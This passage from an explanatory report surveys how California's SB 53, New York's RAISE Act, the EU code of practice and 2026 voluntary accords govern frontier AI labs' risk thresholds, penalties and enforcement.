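California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies most strictly to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using very large amounts of computing power. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they apply safeguards. The law sets no threshold itself and does not require anyone to stop at a particular level.

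A developer can change its framework, but it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. It could therefore loosen a limit, release a model the next day, and publish both three weeks later.

Labs have also limited their legal obligations by publishing compliance frameworks separate from their voluntary safety policies. OpenAI names its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, not the Preparedness Framework, as the document that California law requires. The order to halt at Critical appears only in the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, and its policy page, updated on 2 December 2026, still calls the Responsible Scaling Policy "voluntary". The strictest promises may therefore be the hardest to enforce. However, SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages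 catastrophic risk, which could cover some false claims about the voluntary policies.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under the law. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity, without the safeguards against misaligned actions that its framework required. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act alone for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied. In the 2025 framework, long-range autonomy appears in the description of the risk but not in the list of required safeguards. The accusation therefore has some support in the text, but the wording is unclear enough to make a case difficult.

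In California, only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. A lab with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than an hour, whereas the EU's maximum fine would cost it about 11 days' revenue. California's fine is much too small to deter a valuable launch by itself. For a publicly traded company such as Meta, investor lawsuits over misleading statements could be a larger threat.

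#### New York

New York nearly set a limit in law. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and made the act similar to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish a framework, follow it, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Penalties will be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the amounts in the original bill.

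Under the ban, a lab could not have made a release lawful just by rewriting its own policy. But courts would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable, using the same uncertain evidence that labs have.

| Rule | Does it set a limit? | Must a lab set one? | Must the lab keep to it? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No | Yes, by voluntary promise | Yes, by voluntary promise | None |
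| EU code of practice, under the AI Act | No | Yes, if it signs | Yes, though it may revise the limit | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California's SB 53 | No | It must publish thresholds, but need not promise to stop at them | It must follow its framework, though it may revise it | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No, after amendment | Much as in California | Much as in California | $1 million, then $3 million |

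The state laws also face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### New promises and proposals

In late September 2026, Trump and six companies (Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), but the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Compulsory outside audits would help most with the question that the compliance studies leave open, if the auditors could see how a lab reached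 its decisions.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing warnings about serious incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the call has no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

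Some American proposals would set limits directly. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill has not become law. Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable. His outline for a law instead includes risk assessments, audits, evaluators working inside the labs, "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and rules on the pace of frontier development.

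Under such a law, a lab could no longer move the limit by itself, though it could still lobby the people who set it. Anthropic plans to publish a more detailed policy proposal on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).
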